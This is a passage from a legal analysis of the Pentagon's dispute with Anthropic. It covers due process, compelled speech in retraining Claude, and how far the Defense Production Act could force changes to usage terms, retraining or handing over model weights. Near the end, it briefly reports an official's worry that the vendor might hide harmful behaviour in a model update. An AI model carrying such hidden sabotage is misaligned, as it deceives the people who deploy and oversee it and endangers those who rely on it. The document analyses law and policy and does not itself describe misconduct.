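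The Pentagon's timetable, which allowed 180 days to remove Claude, weakens that finding. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's objection that officials required it to keep supplying the model for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. It is hard to see why the model could stay in service for half a year if the danger was too urgent for a hearing.

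The Pentagon could reply that replacing software takes time, and that an immediate exclusion at least kept more systems from depending on Claude. But it could have paused new purchases by ordinary means while it heard Anthropic's side. Lin's conclusion is more convincing on these facts, although a real emergency could justify the majority's approach.

A hearing after the exclusion is also worth less to the company than one before it. According to the docket, Anthropic received the government's decision on its request for reconsideration around June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February, so any fair reviewer had to be willing to contradict him.

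A company that wins only on due process may still be excluded. In Hesai and the terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit sent the designations back for better procedure without cancelling them, and an agency may reach the same result after a proper hearing. Lin could cancel the Section 3252 designation because it also violated the statute.

### The president's own authority

Courts can stop officials from carrying out a presidential order that has no basis in a statute or the Constitution. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Anthropic argued that Trump's order to every federal agency had no such basis.

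The claim failed mainly because of how Anthropic argued it. The company cited four procurement statutes in passing but did not allege a violation of any particular one. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), an allegation that a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever background authority the Constitution gives him over federal agencies, and its brief reference to Congress's control of spending was not enough.

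Losing this claim made little difference to Anthropic, because Lin relied on free speech and due process grounds to bar the agencies from carrying out the order. A company that a president excluded after a hearing, and without showing hostility to its speech, would have neither ground. It would do better to identify a procurement law that the agencies broke, such as the rules on when they may exclude a particular supplier from a competition.

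### Whether retraining a model would be compelled speech

The free speech question would change if the government ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude instead of punishing it for refusing. The First Amendment generally forbids the government to make people express a message they reject. Anthropic did not make a compelled-speech argument about its model, and neither court ruled on one. Lin also did not decide the company's separate claims of viewpoint discrimination.

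The main precedent in a developer's favour is *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be "pure speech" with original words and images. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, applies the case to how Anthropic trains Claude. Anthropic's employees write a document called a constitution, which sets out the values they want Claude to have, and then train the model on it. An order to retrain Claude could force them to write different values and build them into their product.

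LawAI describes an AI constitution as both a published statement of a company's values and "an operative control mechanism". The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's training covers principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority treated this training as evidence that Anthropic controls the product, but the same evidence would help Anthropic argue that training a model involves expressive choices.

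R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* describes a complaint against Colorado's AI law that compares training decisions to a newspaper's editorial judgments. The complaint draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expressive. *Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic from Hegseth* extends the comparison to safeguards against mass surveillance and AI-controlled weapons.

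Courts have not agreed that a model's answers are speech. One of the first judges to consider the question was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that view contrary to law and logic, and warns that without protection the government could dictate models' answers.

People who think a model's answers are speech disagree about who is speaking. Salib describes some scholars who attribute the answers to the programmers and others who think existing law might give a sufficiently complex AI its own speech rights. The Illusion of More's *Are AI Outputs Protected Speech?* argues by analogy with copyright that the answers are not speech, since copyright protects only human authorship, however expressive a work may seem. The analogy is imperfect because a person who reads aloud a text that nobody owns is still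 speaking. It also does not address Özden's argument, which depends on what Anthropic's employees write and choose before the model produces anything.

A more serious difficulty for developers is that much of what the Pentagon wants from a model is closer to performing a task than expressing a message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that denied their universities federal funds unless the schools gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools opposed the military's exclusion of openly gay people. The Supreme Court held that the statute regulated conduct and left the schools free to voice their disagreement. The government could make a similar argument about a model on a classified network. Only officials would see its answers, few would mistake them for Anthropic's opinions, and the company could still object in public.

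Whether Anthropic's claim succeeded would probably depend on what the government ordered. An order to train Claude to defend a disputed policy whenever someone asked about it would give Anthropic a strong claim, because the company would have to build an opinion into its product. The claim would be much weaker against an order to train Claude to recognise vehicles in satellite images and pass their positions to a weapon, even though the moral objection might be greater. An order to remove Claude's refusal to profile Americans falls between the two, because the refusal reflects a value in Claude's training but the profile would not express a view of Anthropic's.

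Even if a developer persuaded a court to treat retraining as compelled speech, the government could still win if it showed that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it. National defence can be such an interest, but an agency that could buy a suitable model from a willing competitor would struggle to prove that it needed to make this developer retrain its own.

The compelled speech argument is also weaker when the government demands that a developer supply an existing model without its usage policy. The engineers would not have to write or train anything new, and the company would give up a contractual right, much like the trap maker in Dorf's example.

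## What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

An official needs statutory authority to order an AI developer to do something, even if the First Amendment permits the order. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The next day, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether this would be legal depends on what the government is demanding.

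Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Baker (2021) notes in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. The original Act had seven parts, or titles. Title II let the president requisition property that the country needed urgently and could not get on fair terms. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit. A president can therefore no longer seize property under the Act. Titles I, III and VII remain, and Title I contains the power to give orders.

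### Priority orders and allocation

Section 101(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4511) gives the president two powers. The first lets him require a company to perform contracts and orders that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other work. To secure that priority, he may also require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract or order. Congress excluded contracts of employment, so an official cannot use this power to make an engineer take a job.

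The second power is to allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Suppose a company makes 1,000 radios a month and sells them all to shops. If the Army placed a priority order for 300 radios, the company would fill that order first and sell the other 700 to the shops. Under an allocation order, the government need not buy anything. It could tell the company to reserve some of its capacity for future defence orders, or tell a supplier of scarce components how many each radio maker may have.

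Section 101(b) restricts both powers. The president may not use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence.
- The government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so much that it causes appreciable hardship.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them only for controlling the civilian market in general, which a priority order for 300 radios would not do. The narrower reading also fits practice better. According to Baker, the Pentagon alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, and presidents do not make a scarcity finding for each purchase.

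### What counts as national defence

Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" well beyond weapons. The definition in Section 702 now covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection or repair of critical infrastructure. The definition of "services" is similarly broad and includes work needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a critical technology.

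Presidents have delegated most of their Title I powers. Under Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012, agencies may issue priority orders only for programmes that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved in writing as necessary or appropriate for national defence. For military programmes, the Secretary of Defense decides. The approval covers a programme, such as building a type of aircraft, so officials do not need new approval for each purchase.

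A company could argue in court that a purchase has nothing to do with national defence. It would probably struggle, because the Act defines national defence broadly and Congress let the president decide what he or she "deems" necessary. Judges have also had few occasions to set limits. Baker found surprisingly little litigation, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

### How a priority order works

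The Commerce Department runs the main system for priority orders, under rules in 15 CFR part 700. Other departments have similar rules for resources such as food, energy and medical supplies. Under the Commerce rules, an order goes through these steps:

1. The buyer marks the order with a rating. A DO rating puts it ahead of all unrated orders. A DX rating, for the most urgent programmes, puts it ahead of DO orders as well.
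2. The buyer adds a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. A request for delivery "as soon as possible" is not enough.
3. The supplier accepts or rejects the order, normally within 15 working days for a DO rating and 10 for a DX rating. If it rejects the order, it must give its reasons in writing.
4. A supplier that accepts must rearrange its other work as far as necessary to meet the date.
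5. The supplier puts the same rating on orders for the parts it needs, so that its own suppliers also give them priority.

A supplier cannot reject a rated order because it is busy with commercial customers. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would delay rated orders it has already accepted.

The rules also let a supplier refuse an order in several situations, provided it treats its customers alike:

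- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.

If the radio maker always sells with a two-year warranty, for example, it could reject an order from an agency that insists on five years. It could also refuse to build a radar if it has never sold one. But it could not charge the Army a higher price or impose special warranty terms, because Section 707 of the Act requires suppliers to treat rated orders like comparable unrated ones.

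The Commerce Department can override the grounds for refusal, which apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". It could also amend them, because they are in a regulation, whereas the Act itself requires only that the supplier be capable of performing the contract. If the department overrode a ground for refusal, the supplier could still argue that the new order exceeded the Act. A supplier may also ask the department for an exception for exceptional hardship, but must keep complying while it waits unless the department grants temporary relief.

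Commerce must meet stricter conditions for allocation. It may allocate a resource only if priority orders would not meet defence needs, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. It must also spread the burden so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Section 103 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a Title I order, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law may allow a larger fine against a company, but even that would be small for a major technology firm. Its executives might worry more about prison. The government can also ask a federal court under Section 706 to order the company to comply, and a company that defied that order would be in contempt.

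A company that obeys an order under the Act may have to break promises to other customers. Section 707 protects it from liability for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a maker filled the Army's order for radios first and delivered a shop's radios late as a result, the shop could not recover damages from the maker for the delay.

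Courts have also applied this protection to informal pressure. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because the government had pressed manufacturers to put military work first. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that such informal requests could excuse the late deliveries, even without a formal priority order for each delay. The ruling makes it easier for a company to cooperate when officials only hint at using the Act.

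Section 707 does not promise that the government will cover a company's losses. In the 1960s the government used the Act to order the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies, and veterans later sued the manufacturers over its effects on their health. Two of the companies contributed to a settlement and sought reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), reasoning that Congress had given companies a defence against liability but had not promised to reimburse them.

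### Financial incentives and voluntary agreements

Title III lets the government encourage companies to increase production by offering loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and promises to buy, which companies can decline. For most of these, officials must first find that the product is essential to national defence and that industry would not provide it in time without help.

The Trump administration has used Title III heavily for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced the spending to $1 billion Congress provided in July 2025. The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. On October 22, Trump extended the incentives to oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era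 Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

Roll Call noted that several of these projects were in districts or states where Republicans faced contested elections. That alone does not make the spending unlawful, since the definition of national defence has included energy production for years. But it shows how much room a president has to decide what national defence requires.

Title VII contains definitions and several other powers. President Biden based his 2023 reporting order for AI developers on one of them, Section 705. Title VII also establishes the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and lets the president create a reserve of executives to serve in government during an emergency.

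Another Title VII power, in Section 708, covers voluntary agreements between companies, which any company may refuse to join. Competitors that share production plans or divide work between them may violate antitrust law, but Section 708 gives them a defence if someone sues over an agreement the government has approved. Before approval, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

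### How presidents have used the Act

The government used its allocation power most broadly during the Korean War. From 1951 to 1953, under the Controlled Materials Plan, it divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes. Each programme received a quota and passed shares of it to manufacturers. Makers of consumer goods such as cars had to work with what remained. After the plan ended, priority orders became the usual way to use Title I in peacetime.

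Most priority orders are routine. A defence contractor receives a rated contract it wanted anyway, and the rating helps it get parts on time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also uses ratings to get supplies delivered faster after hurricanes.

Orders during the COVID-19 pandemic were more contentious. In March 2020 Trump directed his health secretary to require General Motors to accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. The company had never sold ventilators, so it might have been able to refuse on the second ground. But it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, an established manufacturer. It accepted a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced an unwilling carmaker to start a new business.

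In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country without its approval. But Baker recounts that for most of that spring and summer, the Trump administration used the Act sparingly while health workers lacked protective equipment. It later gave priority to 18 contracts for vaccine and drug materials. The Biden administration used priority contracts to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. It also consulted companies before using the Act, and Baker considers this consultation a better model for AI than a series of sudden orders.

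In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act to increase munitions production, after the war with Iran had reduced American stocks. The military might have used more than half of its inventory of four critical munitions, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. According to The Washington Times (2026), the president's memorandum gave Hegseth authority to use voluntary agreements, which let defence companies work together on shortages in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The memorandum did not order any company to make weapons.

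Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the plan, said it took nine months to prepare, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). The choice of tool makes sense even though the Pentagon could already issue priority orders. A priority rating moves a defence order ahead of commercial ones, but it helps less when several defence customers are waiting for the same parts from a rocket motor supplier, and it does not build another factory.

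### The Nvidia report

In late November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy at the Pentagon, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act as leverage over the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to influence who ran the company. The talks reportedly took place before November 23, when the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on November 12. The Post cited three people familiar with the talks, according to Berliner Zeitung's report on the story.

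The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that officials considered diverting more of Nvidia's manufacturing capacity to military work unless the board brought Huang back. A Pentagon official said that the conversations never happened and that Hegseth, his deputy and the under secretary had made no such proposal. It was unclear whether the idea reached Trump, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the talks as a threat.

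The Act does not expressly let a president appoint or reinstate a company's executives. The reported plan would have depended on priority orders, and the Pentagon can lawfully place those with Nvidia if it needs chips for an approved programme. But the Commerce rules forbid a buyer to use such orders to obtain more of an item than it needs, or sooner than it needs it. An order meant to hurt Nvidia's commercial sales until the board changed its mind would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

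Bill Greenwalt, a specialist on the Act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would have given officials more leverage. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A US priority order could put defence customers first in line for Nvidia's finished chips, but it would not bind a factory in Taiwan.

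If the Post's account is accurate, the officials were less interested in chips than in the burden they could impose by ordering them. Such a threat might work even if a court would reject the order, because a board has to consider the disruption the company could face before a judge rules. The episode is weak evidence that such a threat changed a company's decision, given the denial and the board's reported indifference.

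### When the Act expires

Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Congress has always given these powers an end date and has renewed them more than 50 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

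Trump signed the latest extension on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending law, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The law's text in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the Act's expiration date from September to December 11 and changes nothing else in the Act.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the powers to September 2031 but let a president use priority orders only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The Congressional Research Service observes that the restriction could narrow Title I, which currently requires no emergency. It might not limit presidents much, since they declare national emergencies themselves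 and dozens are already in force. Its effect would depend largely on how closely a court required an order to be connected to the emergency.

By mid-November Congress had not settled the annual defence bill or the Pentagon's funding, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the prospects for both uncertain. Either bill could carry another extension.

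If Congress does not extend the Act by December 11, the president will lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders and to offer financial incentives under it. Contracts already signed under the Act will remain in force. Four provisions have no end date: the protection from liability, the rules for voluntary agreements, the review of foreign investments, and a section that bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval. The Pentagon could therefore continue its munitions agreements after that date even if it could no longer use the Act to give a new order priority.

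## Whether the Act could compel an AI company to change its terms or its model

No court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act would have let Hegseth carry out his threat of February 24, 2026. He never issued an order under the Act for Anthropic to challenge, and the company's two lawsuits concerned the exclusion. The arguments on each side depend on the wording of Section 101, the Commerce Department's rules and a few loosely similar cases.

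Reports of the meeting also differ on what Hegseth would have ordered. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use Anthropic's software "anyway" if the company didn't agree. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the Pentagon would force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs". The first requires only different contract terms, but the second could require new training. AP treated both as possible and quoted Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make the company produce something it considered unsafe.

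Hegseth could not have done all of this on his own authority. The Pentagon may put priority ratings on its contracts, but under the Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules, only Commerce can override a supplier's grounds for refusing a rated contract. A Commerce official must also sign any allocation order. Trump might have avoided both steps by issuing the order himself, since a president's direction takes precedence over an agency's, as Baker notes.

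### Existing products and new ones

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, first asks whether the Act lets the government compel a company to supply something it does not currently make, or only to redirect what it already makes. He then asks whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one. He considers the government's power to demand priority for an existing service well established. He thinks the text arguably favours the government on contract terms, but is more doubtful that it could compel a company to retrain its model.

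Lawyers have not settled whether the Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. Section 101 lets the president give priority to "performance under contracts", which suggests existing contracts, but also lets him require "acceptance", which suggests new ones. Baker argues that if Congress meant to give the government this power, it should have said so clearly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the opposite view on their websites. If they are right, Rozenshtein's distinction matters much less, because the government could order a new product as well as an existing one.

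*Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, shared Rozenshtein's analysis and invited credible contrary views. The agencies' broad reading is a contrary view on products, but it does not address the terms of sale.

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a narrow reading, this stops a company from avoiding the priority requirement by declining the order, but gives the president no say over what the company makes. This reading fits the sentence better, because the stated purpose governs the whole power to require acceptance. A broader reading has some support, since the president may impose the requirement on anyone he finds "capable" of performing, and a company can be capable of making things it has never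 sold.

### Whether a model is a service or a material

Section 101 applies to materials, services and facilities. The Act defines "services" broadly, and it defines "materials" to include products and items of supply, along with technical information needed to use them.

A model that Anthropic runs on its own computers is most naturally a service, because customers send prompts and receive answers without holding the model. A finished model on a classified network looks more like a product, and therefore a material. The Act probably covers both. Commerce also made clear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) that it can authorise a priority rating for an item its rules would not normally cover.

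Whether a hosted model is a "material" or a service matters more for the limits on the president's power. Section 101(b) restricts his control over the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market, but does not mention services. Suppose Trump reserved for military use most of the country's capacity to run hosted models. If hosted models are services, developers could not use Section 101(b) to object. They would have to rely on the Commerce rules, which bar allocations that take a disproportionate share of any company's civilian market.

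### Priority for the existing service

If a bank and a Pentagon logistics office both wanted to run large jobs when Anthropic's computers were full, a rated order would put the Pentagon first. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses this power for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

Anthropic's best objection would be technical. A rated order must include a specific delivery date, but customers use a hosted model continuously. The Commerce rules deal with a similar problem in open-ended supply contracts by requiring a date on each purchase order. The Pentagon could likewise set a date for each block of computing time.

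The government has the much stronger argument here, but winning it would not have ended the dispute. The Pentagon would have received Claude sooner, but on Anthropic's usual terms, which included the two limits.

### The same model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is an existing product, because removing the limits would not change the model's weights. Anthropic could answer that it sells access within certain limits and does not offer Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk".

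The government has the better argument on whether the product is the same. A hired lorry is still the same lorry if the owner drops a clause against taking it abroad. Judge Lin later called Anthropic's usage policy a purely contractual limit because the company could not enforce it technically. That helped Anthropic in court by supporting its claim that it posed no danger to deployed systems, but it would have hurt the company here, because removing a purely contractual limit leaves the product unchanged.

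Anthropic would still have had a second ground for refusal, because a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government could argue that this phrase covers terms such as price and warranty but not what the buyer does after the sale. The same section of the Commerce rules uses the broader phrase "terms and conditions" where it bars suppliers from discriminating against rated orders. The government could also question whether Anthropic's policy was "regularly established", because Anthropic had rewritten it for national security customers and given up further restrictions during the talks.

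Anthropic's answer is more convincing. A software company sells a licence, and much of a licence defines the permitted uses. Under the Pentagon's own purchasing rules, a seller's customary licence is the starting point. Anthropic kept the same two limits while relaxing others and gave the Pentagon looser terms than the public, so it was not discriminating against a defence customer. A rated order from the Pentagon alone would therefore probably have failed.

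Commerce could have overridden that ground for refusal. Anthropic would then have argued that the order exceeded the Act itself, because the president can require a company to accept an order only to give that order priority, and the Pentagon can be served first without removing a usage limit.

The government has a stronger textual argument under the allocation power. Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Trump could have allocated a share of Claude's capacity to the Pentagon on condition that no usage policy applied to that share. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government. Baker is more wary because the executive branch has hardly used the power since the Korean War and nobody has tested what "conditions" means.

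The current rules make allocation difficult to use. Commerce may use it only if priority orders would not be enough or would be too disruptive. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* also requires Commerce to first write a plan that covers the effect on the civilian market. A shortage would have been hard to show, because Anthropic was willing to supply Claude within its limits and other developers were accepting the Pentagon's terms.

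The rules also bar a supplier from answering an allocation order with terms that differ from its earlier ones. Commerce wrote this provision to protect the government from worse terms. The provision is based on the assumption that a supplier's earlier terms will normally continue, but it does not guarantee that the supplier may keep them.

A direct order from Trump might have bypassed the Commerce rules, leaving only the statute to interpret. The government could then have cited the Korean War, when officials decided which programmes received steel and copper. If a president can decide how a scarce metal is used, he can arguably do the same for a scarce service, even if the supplier objects.

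Anthropic could reply that to allocate means to decide who gets a limited supply, and that the conditions must relate to that decision. The Act also bars price controls unless Congress approves them. It would be strange if a president who cannot set the price under Section 101 could rely on the word "conditions" to change the contract's other terms.

This is the closest of the five cases. Without a real shortage, Anthropic's argument seems somewhat stronger, even against an order from the president. A real shortage would considerably improve the government's argument, for instance if the military needed a capability that only one developer could supply.

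### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would require new work from Anthropic, which the government could call a service because the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item. An older version of the definitions, in Chan Robles' *General Provisions*, counted emerging technologies that the president designated as critical, so a designation might have made frontier models critical technology items.

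The government could add that an order for a less restricted Claude would require more of a service that Anthropic has already performed. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) points out that the company had fine-tuned Claude Gov for national security customers, with fewer restrictions than the civilian model. Developers also give government testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

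But a company that adapts a model for some purposes does not offer to adapt it for every purpose. Anthropic never sold a version trained for the two uses it had ruled out, so it could reject the order as one for "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed". Lee and colleagues argue more broadly that removing trained-in restrictions produces a fundamentally different system, one that behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high. That claim is too broad, since Anthropic relaxed some restrictions for Claude Gov and still sold it. It is more persuasive for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic objected that current models are not reliable enough, and an order could remove a refusal without making the model better at the task.

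The closest precedent is the FBI's effort in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein acknowledges that the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress expressly gave the president power to compel companies. But he thinks courts might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

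Anthropic has the stronger argument if the government tries to make it remove restrictions that it has never removed for any customer, even before a court considers whether retraining is compelled speech. The government's argument is better if it seeks modest changes of the kind Anthropic already makes, such as reducing mistaken refusals in permitted intelligence work.

The Act would be hard to enforce in either case. Because it excludes employment contracts, engineers who objected could resign. Those who stayed might do the work half-heartedly, and the Pentagon would struggle to tell poor effort from the ordinary difficulty of training a model.

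### A copy of the weights

The government could describe the weights as a product or as technical information, both of which the Act counts as materials. Anthropic could easily deliver them, so it would clearly count as "capable". It already provides finished models that run on classified networks outside its control, and the government could argue that it was asking for the same copy with fewer restrictions on use.

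That argument overlooks the difference between a customer who may run a deployed model under a licence and a government with its own copy of the weights, which it could study, change and use indefinitely. A priority order for radios entitles the Army to the radios but not to the maker's designs. The Act's reference to technical information doesn't change this, because it covers information "ancillary to the use" of a product, such as a manual.

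The Commerce rules also support Anthropic. They make an exception for things a supplier makes only for its own use, and a company that uses its weights to provide a service and has never sold a copy has a good claim to it. The claim would be weaker if the company had sold copies to a cloud company or another government, because a supplier that has sold such items must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the two years before the order.

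The Act's history is a further obstacle, because Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. If Trump could use Section 101 to permanently take a company's most valuable asset, he would have regained much of that power. Anthropic clearly has the stronger argument here, although a court might uphold a seizure under another law that requires compensation.

### Continued supply after the company withdraws

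If Anthropic had announced that it would stop selling Claude to the military but keep selling it to banks and hospitals, the government could have argued that Claude was still a product the company supplied, and that the rules on rated orders forbid refusing one customer while serving others. If the Pentagon had accepted the usual terms, including the usage policy, its order would have been an ordinary priority order for an existing service.

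The government's argument is stronger than the one Anthropic could make, which is that the priority power applies only to performance under a contract and so ends when the contract does. Baker's doubts about new contracts give Anthropic's reading some support. But it would allow any supplier to escape a priority order by letting its contract run out, and the power to require "acceptance" would have very little effect.

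Such an order would not guarantee the Pentagon access to every future model. If Anthropic retired a version of Claude for all its customers, it could say that it no longer supplied it. If it stopped making Claude Gov, the Pentagon could order the latest commercial model but would have trouble requiring a new national security edition. The Pentagon would notice little at first, because the models on its classified networks can run without Anthropic, but those models would gradually fall behind the commercial versions.

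Anthropic did not try to leave this way. But a rated order for six months of existing service would have given a clearer legal basis to Trump's demand that the company help during the phase-out.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress when officials claim a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

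The government's best answer is that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct private industry. A court could not call compulsion an unexpected use of a law that already makes companies rearrange their production. An order to one developer about two contract clauses is also small compared with a tariff on most of the country's imports.

Anthropic would ask the court to consider how far the power would extend beyond this one order. If "such conditions" let a president remove one company's usage policy, the same words would let him rewrite the terms of any seller whose goods he considered useful for defence. Congress has extended the definition of national defence to energy and critical infrastructure, so the power would cover a large part of the economy.

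The doctrine would probably not affect a priority order, because Congress plainly authorised such orders and agencies have used them for decades. It would matter more for an order to drop the usage policy, where the text is ambiguous and the arguments are otherwise closely balanced. It would matter most for an order to retrain the model or hand over the weights, though a court might not need the doctrine there, since it could rule for the developer on the ordinary meaning of Section 101.

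### Whether a company can be both indispensable and a security risk

Critics thought Hegseth's two threats, to compel Anthropic's cooperation or to designate it a supply chain risk, contradicted each other. The first implied that the company's technology was indispensable, and the second that it was a danger. R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* said that "[b]oth characterizations cannot be true". The Center for American Progress made the same objection, and Rozenshtein found the two positions difficult to reconcile.

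A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and depending on it makes the unreliability more dangerous. An army with only one source of ammunition, for example, is in more danger if that supplier might stop deliveries during a war. An article in Lawfare that criticised the Pentagon's actions still accepted that there were some concerns about the reliability of Claude's vendor.

R Street also overstates what the Act requires. A president may issue a priority order if he considers it "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, without finding that the supplier is irreplaceable.

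The critics have a stronger argument about the remedies. Michael warned that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in an update. If officials believed that, ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been reckless, because it would have forced a supplier they suspected of sabotage to produce a new model. Hegseth could have feared both that Anthropic would leave and that it would tamper with its product. A compulsory order makes sense for the first danger and an exclusion for the second, but he could not have used both remedies for the same model at the same time.

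The threat also bears on whether the designation was lawful, because Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Days earlier, he had considered the model safe enough to order for military use. That gives a court reason to ask what had changed, but it does not prove the finding was false, since he might have changed his mind after Anthropic refused.

### Why a threat can work without an order

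Baker observed in 2021 that having a power available is sometimes enough to get a result "without invoking the law". Rozenshtein argued similarly that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

Much of the pressure on a company comes from the fact that it may have to comply with an order before a court rules on it. Because wilful disobedience is a crime, Rozenshtein and Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. A judge can sometimes do that within days, but unless the judge acted before the order's deadline, the company would have to accept the disputed uses in the meantime. The delay would matter even more if the order were for a copy of the model's weights, because a later ruling could not undo what the government had learned from them.

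The Act also reduces the legal risk of complying, because it protects a company that obeys from other customers' claims for damages. Anthropic's directors therefore had to weigh a legal argument they might win against a compromise that would carry less legal risk. Refusing would also isolate the company, because several competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

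Hegseth also had something to lose, because the Pentagon needed Congress to renew the Act's main powers, which it used for routine orders and which were then due to expire on September 30. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused him of using the Act to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that he would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Act.

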